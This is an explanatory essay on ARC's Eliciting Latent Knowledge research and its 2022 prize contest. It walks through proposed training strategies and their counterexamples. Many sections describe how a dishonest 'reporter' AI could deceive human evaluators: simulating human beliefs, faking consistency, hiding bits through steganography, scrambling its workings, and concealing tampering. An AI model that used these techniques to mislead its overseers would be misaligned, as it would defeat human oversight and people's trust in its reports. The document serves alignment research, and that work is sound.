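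Suppose a competent robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. At the moment of tampering, it may still be unclear whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that no human would notice it. A reporter can therefore save computation by outputting "safe" at that point, without working out whether the theft happens. Training favours this reporter only if the shortcut saves some computation on the training set, and the breaker needs to assume only that it sometimes does. The Alignment Research Center later used a counterexample with the same structure against contest entries that let the reporter choose which activations to read.

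This bad reporter searches for the truth but wrongly accepts the human's belief as a substitute, so it is much closer to an honest reporter than the original human simulator is.

### Penalizing reporters that fit many predictors

A direct translator works like a dictionary for one particular predictor. To check for a diamond in the room, it might test whether node 38 equals node 187, but this test would produce gibberish with a predictor that stored something else in those nodes. A human simulator reads only the nodes that hold the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that stores those in the same way. The builder can penalize each reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works well with, where working well means roughly that its answers look plausible to a person.

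Christiano and colleagues justify this penalty in terms of description length. Someone who already knows the human's model can learn a lot about the predictor from a dictionary between the two. The direct translator's parameters therefore help describe the predictor as well as answer questions, and the builder can credit the translator with the bits this saves.

Let *K* be the length of the predictor's description. The credit can't exceed *K*, so the honest reporter's cost is at least T(N) − *K*. If larger predictors have longer descriptions, the credit may grow as fast as T(N), and there may be no crossing point.

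A bad reporter can also earn the credit. It memorizes what the predictor should look like and checks a random part of it before each answer. If the predictor passes, the reporter answers as a human simulator would; otherwise it gives a nonsense answer. It therefore works with exactly one predictor, as the penalty requires. Memorizing the predictor adds *K* bits to the reporter's complexity and the credit subtracts them, so the net total is still *H*. With the earlier numbers and a *K* of 500,000 bits, the honest reporter scores better only while T(N) is below 1,500,000. The crossing point rises from 90 million nodes to 140 million, but this makes little difference because the breaker can choose any *N*.

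The breaker therefore wants a predictor that has an enormous Bayes net and a very short description.

### The Game of Life as a test case

The breaker can take such a predictor from the Game of Life, which ARC had already used to illustrate ontology mismatch. In the game, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells are dead in the next step. A predictor that uses these rules can be very short and still track an enormous grid. It generates possible histories of the grid, discards those that conflict with the observations, and forecasts from the rest.

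The imagined inhabitants see only the live-cell count of each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They know of a five-cell object that moves diagonally and a 13-cell object that moves in straight lines at twice the speed. They call a region "active" when it grows and shrinks in ways they can't explain, and they have noticed that an active region emits a five-cell object in 2% of steps.

Suppose someone asks how likely a certain object is to be at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object, then adds the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there at that time. The human simulator turns each history into block counts, works out what the inhabitants would infer from them, and reports that inference.

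The breaker now makes the objects larger, while the rules still take three sentences to state. The direct translator has to store each pattern and compare it with the grid cell by cell, so its length and running time grow in proportion to the number of cells. The inhabitants' model records only an object's size and habits, and a size of 1,000,000 cells takes about 20 bits to store. ARC also assumes that the inhabitants' observations become coarser as the objects grow, so their inference still takes little computation. Once the objects are large enough, the human simulator can be both shorter and faster than the direct translator.

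This shows that the breaker's assumptions about length, running time and a simple predictor can all hold in the same world. It is less clear that they could all hold in a world like ours. A real predictor also needs a long description of the starting conditions, including which arrangements of atoms make up people. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this saves the builder's strategy, because a human simulator would describe the people in the predictor's world just as fully as the direct translator would. They add that the question "isn't completely settled".

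### Penalizing inconsistency across inputs

A human simulator treats each case separately and gives whichever answer would be most convincing. People who compared its answers across many cases might find two almost identical plans, one with obvious tampering and the other with none reported.

Christiano and colleagues describe a subtler sign. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. Across a range of situations, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera to hide the theft. Some plans have a feature X that looks innocuous but is the first step in corrupting the camera, such as repeatedly reading one location in computer memory. When X is present, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49%. A person who notices X doesn't see its importance and still puts the chance at 1%. The predictor therefore gives a 50% chance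 that the video will show a diamond, while the person gives 2%.

The human simulator explains the predictor's videos as the person would. When a diamond appears, the person considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so across all cases with feature X the simulator reports each about 25% of the time. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video.

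| Cases with feature X | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Diamond safe | 25% | 1% |
| Both | under 1% | about 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were independent | about 6% | about 0.5% |

The simulator's answers contain a strong negative correlation that comes from human reasoning and has no counterpart in the vault. A regularizer can detect and penalize such correlations.

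This is meant to make dishonesty difficult. A bad reporter has no access to the other cases that will appear alongside the one it is given, so it may have to account for an enormous number of combinations. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about a weak verifier who questions two powerful provers. If the provers can't communicate, the verifier can check a much broader class of claims than with a single prover, because two lying provers would have to give consistent answers without knowing what the other had been asked.

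The breaker answers that the reporter can learn to make its answers look consistent. The reporter starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for places where people would expect a suspicious correlation, and changes its answers to push the correlation the other way, without contradicting the video. Most of this work depends only on the human's model, so it takes little computation however large the predictor becomes.

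One step does depend on the predictor. To choose which way to push, the reporter has to determine whether the human overestimates or underestimates the chance of seeing a diamond when X is present. Running the full predictor on many cases would take a lot of computation, but the reporter might use a model of intermediate size instead. If the human's net has size *N*, the intermediate model 2*N* and the predictor 10¹² × *N*, the reporter can run the intermediate model many times and still use far less computation than the direct translator.

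Christiano and colleagues call the general argument "very far from watertight". They describe the cheating method only roughly and for one family of checks, and think some other check may well give honesty a large computational advantage. They also found a problem for the builder that doesn't depend on the breaker's argument. The cheating reporter can push a correlation past zero, so it may look *more* consistent than the honest one. They had "very little idea" whether this would defeat the whole approach.

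### Strategies that had no clear counterexample

The report also describes three strategies that ARC found more promising. They had no clear counterexamples in 2021, partly because nobody had specified the strategies in enough detail to construct one.

Some bad reporters seem to contain an honest one, and one strategy exploits this. The reporter that stops early, for example, has to look for both the truth and the human's belief. Under imitative generalization, a person with AI help would play the training game as well as possible, using a direct translator and various shortcuts as separate tools. Developers could then ask the same person to set the shortcuts aside and answer honestly. For this to work, the regularizers have to push typical bad reporters into using direct translation internally. ARC thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that the regularizers could be improved enough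 to do this.

Another strategy shortens the direct translator by leaving a search to fill in part of it. For a predictor that models the world in terms of quarks, the reporter might specify only that a diamond is some rare arrangement of quarks, found in the earth's mantle, that is hard and sparkly. The search would then find an arrangement that fits these facts. It is hard to describe the search so that it can't return the human simulator, and ARC wasn't sure that any such description exists.

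ARC was most enthusiastic about examining the reasons a reporter is consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11 minutes. A direct translator may satisfy this expectation because the predictor has one neuron for each fact and a strong connection between them. A human simulator satisfies it because it searches for stories that people would find consistent. If training could distinguish these reasons, it could reward the reporter whose consistency comes from the predictor. Christiano and colleagues admit that they couldn't say what a reason is or exactly what they would do with one.

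If ARC had to use a powerful AI at short notice, it would train many reporters with different data and regularizers, and reject a plan if *any* of them reported tampering. Strategies that fail in the worst case would still be useful, because only one reporter has to detect the tampering. ARC expected that even this approach would almost certainly fail in large models that learn to do their own optimization.

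### What a later proposal had to survive

*Prizes for ELK proposals* gathered the breaker's assumptions into a list. A new strategy had to work in a world with all of these features at once, or come with an argument that some of them are impossible or contradict one another:

- The mismatch between the predictor's concepts and the human's can be so severe that translating between them takes a very complex function.
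- The human's net is simpler than the predictor's, by any margin the breaker likes.
- The predictor's net can be of any size, and a single human concept may depend on a fixed fraction of it, so direct translation can take any amount of computation.
- The human simulator can cheaply do inference that is good enough to match the direct translator, and a human questioner can't think of questions that would make this hard.
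- A model can sometimes tell what a person will believe, even with AI help, before it can tell what is true.
- The predictor's net has a short description, much simpler than the human's net.
- Some plans lead to tampering that the predictor foresees and that doesn't look suspicious to the human.
- After some kinds of tampering, no further action reveals that anything is wrong, perhaps because the camera and machinery are now connected to a convincing simulation.
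- Some undetectable tampering has nothing in common, as far as people can understand, with detectable tampering, and its early steps are of no use for tampering that people could detect.

The last two go beyond the 2021 report. ARC extended its counterexamples after outsiders suggested new strategies, and in a follow-up post it responded to ideas from four of those outsiders, including Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell.

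The list describes the human's net as simpler than the predictor's, and the predictor as having the simpler description. Both can be true. In the Game of Life, the predictor's net has far more working parts, but a few short rules generate them all.

Some features are also easier to dispute than others, which the bare list doesn't show. ARC didn't claim to know that a severe ontology mismatch would occur, and thought it possible that AI models mostly use human concepts. It saw more hope of getting around the counterexample in which inference takes little computation than around any earlier counterexample in the report. The list's entry for it leaves open that an algorithm's designer could invent a trick for generating hard questions.

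The moves also changed ARC's view of the problem. Christiano and colleagues had first thought that the main difficulty of ELK was finding *any* loss function that gives a lower loss to the direct translator than to the human simulator. By the end of the report, they thought that several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the human simulator counterexample, and they no longer knew whether a fundamental difficulty remained or only a series of technical ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

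## What the 2022 contest asked for and how its entries were broken

A reader of ARC's 2021 report suggested a builder-breaker tournament. ARC replied that it was planning a narrower contest, for ELK proposals. In that contest, entrants took the builder's role and ARC did most of the breaking.

*Prizes for ELK proposals* required an entry to survive every counterexample on ARC's list, so that only a new assumption about the world could defeat it, but did not require it to solve ELK. ARC mainly wanted people to understand the problem well enough to start contributing, so an entry could win with an idea ARC had already considered. ARC invited entrants to email rough outlines. It advised anyone proposing a regularizer to find at least one concrete test case with all the listed features and confirm that the regularizer favoured the direct translator there.

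ARC's replies to comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals* clarified which counterexamples would rule out an entry. One reader asked whether an exponentially unlikely counterexample would count. ARC was happy with a strategy that used random choices and sometimes failed, as long as the chance of failure was small in every possible world. Another reader suggested that copies of an AI undergoing consistency checks might leave hints for one another in the environment. ARC thought this was an important family of counterexamples but didn't ask entrants to handle it, and would have given its top prize to a strategy that failed only in this way.

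The requirement to be competitive was harder to define. One entrant suggested rewarding the predictor for having concepts that people could recognise, which would prevent a severe ontology mismatch. A commenter replied that the best predictor might be incomprehensible, so a developer who insisted on familiar concepts would lose to one who didn't. The entrant objected that every penalty on the human simulator also pushes the AI away from what it would most easily learn. The reply was that changes to the reporter add much less to the cost of training. If training the reporter costs 10% as much as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's cost adds only another 10% of the predictor's cost, while a restriction on the predictor can weaken the whole system. In practice, entrants could not change the predictor's training.

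### A bar that could rise

If several entries relied on a similar idea, ARC could describe the idea in a comment, credit its source and post a counterexample. Every later entry then had to survive that counterexample too.

The bar probably rose less during the contest than this rule suggests. In *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced that it had evaluated 30 proposals submitted before 14 January, but it planned to publish summaries and counterexamples only after the final deadline of 15 February. Later entrants therefore worked without most of what ARC had learned from the earlier entries. David Dalrymple, one of the outsiders whose ideas ARC had examined before the contest, commented on the announcement that he looked forward to seeing the proposals and counterexamples so that people could build on each other's ideas. ARC later admitted that its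 standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest.

### Extra sensors, experiments and visible tampering

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* covers the ideas ARC received before the contest, from Dalrymple, Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and John Maxwell. These researchers hoped that a new sensor or experiment would expose tampering that the existing cameras missed, or that covert tampering would resemble tampering people can see.

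In one proposal, the developer installs extra cameras or microphones, never asks the predictor to forecast their readings, and shows those readings to the people who label the training data. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that predicts what all the sensors will show and gives the answer a person would infer from the full set. This reporter may need little more computation than the original human simulator, because the AI can notice the extra sensors or guess where they are from the developer's past actions. A commenter replied that developers control the AI's data, so they could train it on data from before the installation and leave out any record of their own past actions.

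Another proposal uses hypothetical sensors. The developer installs randomly chosen sensors and trains a model to predict each sensor's reading from its description, so that people can ask what a sensor that was never built would have shown. But every sensor in the training data existed. A well-informed model may treat the description of a missing sensor only as evidence that someone entered something odd in the dataset, and predict accordingly. The same commenter suggested adding doctored examples of how missing sensors should behave. The reply was that the model might learn to predict the process that produced those examples, which brings back the original problem.

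Some tampering might also defeat every possible sensor. Tiny machines could replace the objects in the room with fakes, and if somebody broke an egg, the machines could make a cracking sound and quickly produce a yolk. One prize winner argued in the comments on the contest rules that some small sensor should detect such machines before they had all become active and destroyed it. The winner proposed a "terrifier", an AI that looks for the sensors whose predicted readings are most likely to make people reject a plan. But the builder had to prove that undetectable machines were impossible.

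Developers could also run an experiment after the AI has acted. ARC objected that the room with the most tampering might look the safest, based on a formula in which 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering take *N* steps to undo. Its example of 1,100 steps doesn't quite support the objection, because undoing them takes 100 steps, which only equals the formula's minimum for tampering from scratch.

The argument works with *N* = 300. The AI then tampers for 3,100 steps, and people need 300 steps to expose it, more than the 200 steps of a fresh attempt. If the old tampering also prevents fresh tampering, the room looks safer than one the AI never touched.

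An experiment can also fail because the AI has tampered with the instruments that record its result or the machinery that carries it out. The AI might tamper even with equipment it needs for its own work, because it may have built other tools by then, or it could hide the information it needs inside an innocent-looking video.

The last proposal looks for similarities between covert and visible tampering. An AI that makes a camera show a diamond could probably make it show something physically impossible by changing a few actions. People who saw the impossible video would know that the original plan was suspicious, even if they didn't understand how either plan worked.

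ARC's counterexample is a plan in which any small change prevents the tampering. The AI first installs a device that will cut power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. If somebody changes action 34,279 to make the tampering visible, the device disables the AI and no tampering happens. ARC admitted that this example was extreme. A less contrived one is a chaotic environment, where changing the action at step 17 can affect which actions are possible at step 140.

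### Random answers and disguised simulators

The Alignment Research Center received 197 entries and described families of proposals that covered about 90% of them, grouped by the counterexamples that broke them. The family that was easiest to break relied on a difference between the two kinds of reporter: the human simulator gives the same answer in any two worlds that look alike on camera, while the direct translator may give different ones. In these proposals, the builder rewards reporters for answers that are hard to predict or that change with the predictor's internal state.

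A bad reporter can earn this reward by treating the predictor's state as a random seed. It uses the seed to pick a world that a person would consider possible after seeing the video, then describes that world. Its answers vary, but they have nothing to do with what happened. ARC's list already covered this strategy, so the best of these entries received only an honourable mention.

Other entrants tried to recognise the human simulator by its contents. It must contain a model of how people think, so access to its activations should help a second AI predict human behaviour. The builder penalises any reporter that gives this help. The breaker responds with an obfuscated simulator, whose workings are so scrambled that nothing else can use them. If simulation is much simpler and faster than direct translation, it remains simpler and faster even with the scrambling added.

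One entrant proposed a similar idea and then broke it. The idea was to train a human simulator on purpose and penalize the real reporter for resembling it, either in how much computation it used or in which parts of the predictor it read. The entrant then pointed out that a dishonest reporter could waste some computation and read a few parts at random to avoid the penalty.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) extreme example of scrambling was indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works while preserving what it does. A commenter on ARC's results objected that this took an enormous amount of computation. In 2017, obfuscating a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true took 23.5 minutes and produced 11.6 gigabytes. ARC replied that the added computation was a constant factor for a given level of security, so the breaker could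 always choose a predictor large enough that honesty would take even more computation. ARC also thought much simpler scrambling would defeat the actual entries.

The commenter accepted this as a counterexample under the contest's standard, but still expected interpretation to work in practice, because networks learn activations that their own later layers can use, and another network should be able to learn to use them too. ARC agreed that gradient descent could probably do this. For the entries to work, though, undoing the scrambling also had to be simpler than getting from a direct translator to a human simulator.

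### Reporters that are useful to another AI

Random answers vary as much as honest ones but are hard to use. The most common approach among the prize winners was to train the reporter together with an auxiliary AI that uses the reporter's answers to perform a task. The reporter gets a higher reward if its answers help. In most versions, the auxiliary AI has to guess the predictor's activations. In others, it predicts future observations or tries to attack or defend the sensors.

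The builder hopes that an honest answer such as "the robber has the diamond" gives the auxiliary AI information it can use immediately. A reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed may give answers that contain as much information, but recovering the seed from them could take an enormous amount of computation. The strategy is therefore most plausible when the auxiliary AI has limited computing power.

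Rewarding the reporter for helping a *person* predict the video doesn't work. The human simulator has already predicted the whole video, and it describes a world that works as the person expects. A person who reasons from that description will predict the video well, perhaps better than from honest answers.

The simplest way to break the strategy is steganography, hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. The reporter might answer "the diamond is safe" or "the diamond is secure". A person takes these to mean the same thing, but the choice of word can give the auxiliary AI one bit of information about the predictor, and fifty such choices can give it 50 bits.

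Questions that people can't answer give the reporter another channel. Suppose there are 100 independent yes-or-no questions of this kind and the true answer to each is "yes" 90% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) An honest answer to one question carries

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

or about 47 bits for all 100. A reporter that ignores the truth and uses each answer as a symbol in a code can send 100 bits. Unless the true answers are as unpredictable as fair coin tosses, the code carries more information, so training favours it over honesty.

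ARC believed channels like these are almost always available. The breaker could use them without making any substantial new assumption about the world, so ARC gave only honourable mentions to entries that failed this way.

Better entries made it harder for the reporter to pass hidden information through its answers. Some removed variations in wording or asked only questions with a few possible answers. Some also required the answers to be consistent, so that the reporter couldn't make up each one separately. For example, the reporter couldn't report both that the robber came in through the roof and that the roof was sealed all night.

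The dishonest reporter now has to produce a complete story that fits the video and everything a person knows about the world, and choose it so that the auxiliary AI can recover the message. In ARC's terms, it encodes the message in a random sample from the human's posterior distribution (the probabilities a person would give to possible worlds after seeing the video). This may take far more computation than switching between "safe" and "secure".

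To break these entries, ARC looked for facts that the reporter could describe differently without affecting its other answers. Its simplest example was what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The builder can exclude questions that have nothing to do with the vault, but when people think tampering is possible, the video leaves many relevant facts uncertain too. If the camera might be showing a fake scene, a person can't tell where the robber is standing or what he is carrying, and the reporter can use its answers about those details as its code.

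The facts left open include whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The reporter may therefore output "tampering" in one case and "no tampering" in another because of the message it is encoding, even though the developer needs to know whether tampering occurred.

ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could generally do this with a practical amount of computation, but it could imagine worlds where the encoding was efficient, which was all the worst-case standard required. Efficient encoding was still a substantial new assumption, so the entries that forced ARC to make it won prizes.

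### An entry that ran the reporter backwards

One entrant denied in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's results that steganography broke their entry. They proposed a generator, which takes a question and its answer and learns what internal states of the predictor tend to go with them. To answer a question *Q* about a state *z*, the developer tries each possible answer *A* and chooses the one with the highest value of

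P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A).

By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the probability that *A* is the right answer given *z*. Suppose "yes, the diamond is in the room" has a prior probability of 90%, and the generator makes *z* a thousand times more likely given "no" than given "yes". The odds of "no" against "yes" are 0.1 × 1,000 to 0.9 × 1, or about 111 to 1.

The entrant hoped training would find a generator that turns the word "diamond" directly into the predictor's representation of a diamond. A dishonest generator would first have to compute all the situations in which a person would say "diamond", so a penalty on computation would count against it. A hidden code wouldn't help, since the generator scores best by matching the true distribution of states.

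Another participant worried that the generator would learn to associate "yes" with both a real diamond and a picture of one. The entrant replied that this wouldn't be a terrible failure, because an AI trying to make the answer "yes" would then protect both.

Christiano conceded that he might have misunderstood the entry. He came to see it as more promising than the versions that steganography could defeat, and offered a tentative new counterexample. The answers in training are always correct, so the generator can infer that nobody has fooled the person who gave them. But if it fills in the signs of successful covert tampering before the diamond's location, it may infer that the person was probably wrong and stop using the answer to locate the diamond. Christiano thought a counterexample like this would work, but he hadn't yet described it formally.

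### Continuity

One prize-winning strategy penalizes sudden changes in the reporter's answers. In its example, a robber tries to hide the theft by putting a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows the diamond still in place. Putting up the screen takes one second on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The tenth takes about two milliseconds and fits between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because the events were nearly the same. The human simulator says that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts and suddenly says that it is safe in the tenth.

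The builder has to define a small change in the world, and the obvious definition is a small change in the predictor's activations. But the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding the word "not" reverses the meaning. The direct translator would then have to change its answers abruptly, and a human simulator could easily be smoother.

Requiring the predictor to use a more continuous representation doesn't solve this, because the world can also change abruptly. A slight difference in a ball's momentum may put it in a completely different place a few seconds later. ARC had found no definition of continuity that reliably favoured the direct translator, and hadn't seen one in the entries.

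### Limiting and compressing what the reporter sees

Several entrants offered new versions of ARC's penalty on late-computed variables. These versions restricted which activations the reporter could read. Some entrants also trained a "reconstructor" to predict the video from the same activations and penalized the reporter if the reconstructor succeeded.

If the reporter can choose the activations as it goes, it can stop early once it can tell what a person will believe, as in ARC's 2021 counterexample. ARC was unsure whether this counted as a new counterexample. Most of the entries had other parts that took more work to break.

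The builder could instead assign a fixed set of activations to each question. But a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world might store the same kind of fact in a different place each time, depending on what it inferred first. An honest reporter that can read only the assigned activations might then be unable to answer.

Other entrants gave each of many reporters a random subset of the activations, hoping that some subsets would allow translation but not simulation. Suppose each subset includes each activation with 99.9% probability, translation needs 1,000 particular activations, and simulation needs ten others. About 37% of the subsets allow translation (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but 99% of those also allow simulation (0.999¹⁰), so the method hardly helps.

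A more ambitious strategy trains a compressor to choose what to discard from the predictor's state, leaving a short summary that can be used to answer a large set of questions but not to reconstruct the video. In ARC's counterexample, the compressor uses the human simulator to estimate how likely a person would think each combination of answers is, then uses those estimates to encode the combinations as efficiently as possible. The summary therefore reproduces the person's mistakes. It can also be shorter than any summary that supports honest translation, because it leaves out everything that means nothing to a person.

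ARC said it was unsure about this counterexample. The most straightforward version requires considering every possible world, and 50 independent yes-or-no questions already have about 10¹⁵ combinations of answers. Shortcuts exist in some settings, but the breaker has to assume one exists here. ARC thought the strategy made a bad reporter's job harder, and expected the best compressor to use something like direct translation in some places and human imitation in others.

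### Asking what would have happened

Another strategy tests whether the reporter's answers correspond to causes inside the predictor. A person picks a question and asks what would follow if its answer had been different, for example if the diamond had not been in the room. The training procedure finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer, reruns the later parts of the predictor's computation, and puts further questions to the reporter. The person then judges whether the new answers make sense together.

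This would be easiest if each answer depended on a few fixed variables in the predictor. ARC had already argued against relying on that, since the predictor may not store a given kind of fact in a fixed place.

Without fixed places, a bad reporter can cheat by monitoring one small part of the predictor's computation, which ARC calls the "signal". If the signal looks normal, the reporter acts as a human simulator. If something has changed the signal, the reporter treats the change as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond is missing", and gives the answers a person would give under that supposition.

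Changing the signal may take far fewer alterations than realistically changing the predictor's representation of the room, so the search for the smallest change picks the signal. The answers that follow all seem plausible because the reporter gets them from a model of human reasoning.

### Growing the reporter along with the predictor

Some entrants proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last and each with its own reporter, instead of starting with a large and alien predictor. A direct translator may be the simplest reporter for the first predictor. After that, the builder penalizes only the difference between one reporter and the next. Switching to a human simulator always adds a certain amount of complexity, so if the steps are small enough, updating the translator should be easier than switching.

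ARC compared this with the common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained early on to be honest will remain honest, because staying honest takes only small updates.

The counterexample is a world with two fundamentally different ways of making predictions and nothing in between. In the Game of Life, one predictor could track individual cells and another gliders, small patterns that move across the grid. A predictor might start with one method, give a little weight to the other, and gradually shift towards it. Its predictions would change smoothly, but an honest reporter would need a whole new translator as soon as the second method appeared. If that translator takes 10 million bits to describe and a human simulator takes one million, training adds the simulator. The finished reporter may then be honest about facts that the predictor represents in the old way and dishonest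 about the rest.

A predictor might also learn its own way to convert between the two methods, which the reporter could reuse. To rule this out, the breaker has to assume that the predictor would gain more by using the same complexity to improve the new method. One participant suggested training each predictor's reporter to reproduce the activations of the slightly simpler predictor before it, and translating into human terms only at the end of the chain. They saw that this could still fail if a small increase in complexity suddenly brought a large improvement.

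### Putting the human model to work

The predictor could also delegate some of its work to an AI that reasons with human concepts. The reporter translates the predictor's current state into human terms, that AI draws conclusions from it, and the reporter translates the conclusions back. This might save the predictor some computation if the reporter describes the state honestly, but not if the reporter is a human simulator, which has already done the same reasoning to produce its description.

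ARC's counterexample is a false description that gets the second AI to do even more work. If the predictor needs the result of a long calculation, the reporter can describe a room with a computer in the corner running that calculation, and add that everything depends on its output. The second AI then spends most of its effort on the calculation, even though the computer doesn't exist and the description has almost no connection to the real room.

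### Better evaluators, and how far the entries converged

Several entrants wanted to train the reporter on increasingly careful human judgments and hoped that it would extrapolate to the truth. ARC worried that the reporter might instead learn to imitate an evaluator who was somewhat better than any in the training data but could still be fooled by some tampering.

A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* defended a version with 100 levels of evaluator, in which the reporter never sees the best evaluator's labels. The reply was that a powerful model might work out how that evaluator thinks anyway. The first randomly drawn program to do perfectly in training might be an imitator, and the builder has to show that training won't find one. The commenter then suggested judging each case with a random committee of 50 experts from a pool of 100. There are about 10²⁹ such committees, far too many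 to imitate one by one, but the commenter conceded that the scheme wasn't foolproof in the worst case.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, and several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples new to it. But most entries explored approaches ARC had also considered, and it wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. This convergence is only weak evidence that few other approaches exist, because ARC had pointed entrants to the same report and list of counterexamples and told them it was most interested in strategies that look inside the model.

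When a reader asked for ARC's overall view after the contest, Mark Xu answered that he thought progress was rapid. About nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick, but ARC hadn't found a fundamental obstacle. He put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at perhaps one in three, and didn't expect ARC to settle for an easier version until a counterexample showed why the original was impossible. Another commenter called this approach a mistake that excluded the most promising directions. The commenter argued that data generally fit many possible models, so a solution has to assume something about the model's structure, which it can't do if it must work for every model.

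## How prize money and credit were divided between builders and breakers

The contest rules offered money mainly to builders. ARC did most of the breaking itself and sorted the entries by the counterexamples that broke them.

### What ARC offered to pay for

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal that handled every listed counterexample. It would pay $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered before if the proposal seemed promising enough or if breaking it required a new idea. It offered amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew, proposals that came with novel counterexamples, and entries that clarified the problem or were interesting in some other way.

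The $5,000 prize rewarded builders for making the breaker's job harder. The clause about novel counterexamples also rewarded breaking, but only when entrants submitted a proposal along with a counterexample to it. ARC advertised no prize for breaking someone else's proposal.

Suppose Alice submits a new penalty on dishonest reporters and Bob finds a counterexample to it. Alice may still win $5,000 if the counterexample needs a new assumption about the world. Bob can't claim a prize for the counterexample, and if ARC posts it, his own later entries must handle it too.

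Bob could still have entered a strategy in order to refute it, because the rules let an entrant describe a very broad idea and then present a new counterexample showing that the whole category fails. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also awarded prizes at its discretion, so it could have paid him anyway. But when ARC announced the results, the only criterion it gave for winning was the builder's test, which a proposal passed if ARC thought it handled all the counterexamples listed so far.

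Some outsiders contributed counterexamples without any prospect of payment. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one reader noticed that ARC's counterexample to penalizing late-computed variables seemed to require tampering in the training data, and offered a version that didn't. Rohin Shah had privately sent ARC the idea of asking about hypothetical sensors, along with a counterexample to it. He isn't among the four people who received retroactive prizes from ARC, though he may have declined one.

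The emphasis on building suited the contest's purpose. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropy executive who sat on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire, and he invited readers to continue the game with one more builder's move. A good proposal has to get past all the breaker's earlier moves, so it shows that its author has understood both sides of the game so far, whereas a counterexample to a single entry might show much less.

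### What ARC paid

ARC gave retroactive prizes for proposals made before the contest opened: $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. It then added the relevant counterexamples to the list that new entries had to survive. One of these winners said the award made them want to try harder at ELK. Maxwell and Kumar later won prizes in the contest, Kumar as part of a team of three.

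| Stage | Proposals | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retroactive prizes | 4 recipients | $1,000 to $5,000 | $11,000 |
| First round (received before 14 January 2022) | 30, from 25 people | $5,000 to $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Whole contest | 197 | 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 | $274,000 |

The last row appears to include the first round but not the retroactive prizes, because awards of $2,000 and $3,000 fit neither of its categories. If so, ARC spent $285,000 in all.

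About 16% of the 197 proposals won a prize and another 12% received an honourable mention. The honourable mentions totalled $24,000, which leaves $250,000 for the 32 prizes, an average of about $7,800. Most prizes must therefore have been close to the $5,000 minimum.

ARC did not award any $50,000 prizes. The largest award was $20,000, to Sam Marks, the only person listed under the strategy of requiring a reporter's answers to change continuously. ARC had already considered approaches similar to most of the entries, which may explain why none qualified for the top prize. But some entries contained tricks and perspectives new to ARC, so the top prize must have required more than novelty.

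In the first round, the Alignment Research Center made seven awards, with an average of $10,000. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Scott Viteri, Jacob Hilton and an anonymous entrant called "P" received $10,000 each. Maria Shakhova received $5,000, and Hilton shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel. (ARC wrote that there were eight winners, but its list contains seven different people.)

If each of those awards counts as one prize, 23% of the first 30 proposals won, compared with 15% of the 167 that followed. The later prizes averaged $7,200. ARC admitted that its standards had been slightly inconsistent between the two halves. These figures could mean that ARC judged the second half more strictly, or that the strongest entrants submitted early.

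ARC promised anyone who sent in several proposals at least the prize that their best one would have won alone, but warned that it might not pay much more. This discouraged people from splitting one idea into several entries, although it also weakened their incentive to keep looking after finding one good proposal.

### Who received credit

The Alignment Research Center named the prize winners in its results and grouped them by strategy. The largest group, with 16 individuals or teams, used the strategy of training a reporter to be useful to another AI. The group that limited how much of the predictor the reporter may read has six names, and the other four groups have one to three names each.

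These lists are incomplete. They contain 29 names or teams for 32 prizes, and Karnofsky appears twice. Viteri and Mandel, who both won money in the first round, are missing. ARC also described a seventh prize-winning strategy, in which the predictor delegates work to an AI that reasons with human concepts, but didn't name anyone who proposed it. Nor did it name the recipients of the 24 honourable mentions.

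Almost all the counterexamples are uncredited. ARC wrote that several submissions contained counterexamples it hadn't seen before, but the results don't identify those counterexamples or who submitted them. For example, the results name who thought of requiring continuity, but not who thought of the counterexample to it. ARC presumably came up with many of the counterexamples itself and may have seen no reason to say so, but readers can't tell which of the uncredited ones, if any, came from outsiders.

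Karnofsky described ARC at the time as two people, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. ARC wrote the rules, looked for the counterexamples, decided whether each one was new, and paid the winners. Its decisions about novelty affected the size of the prize, since an entry that simple steganography could defeat earned at most $1,000, while one that forced ARC to assume the harder kind earned at least $5,000.

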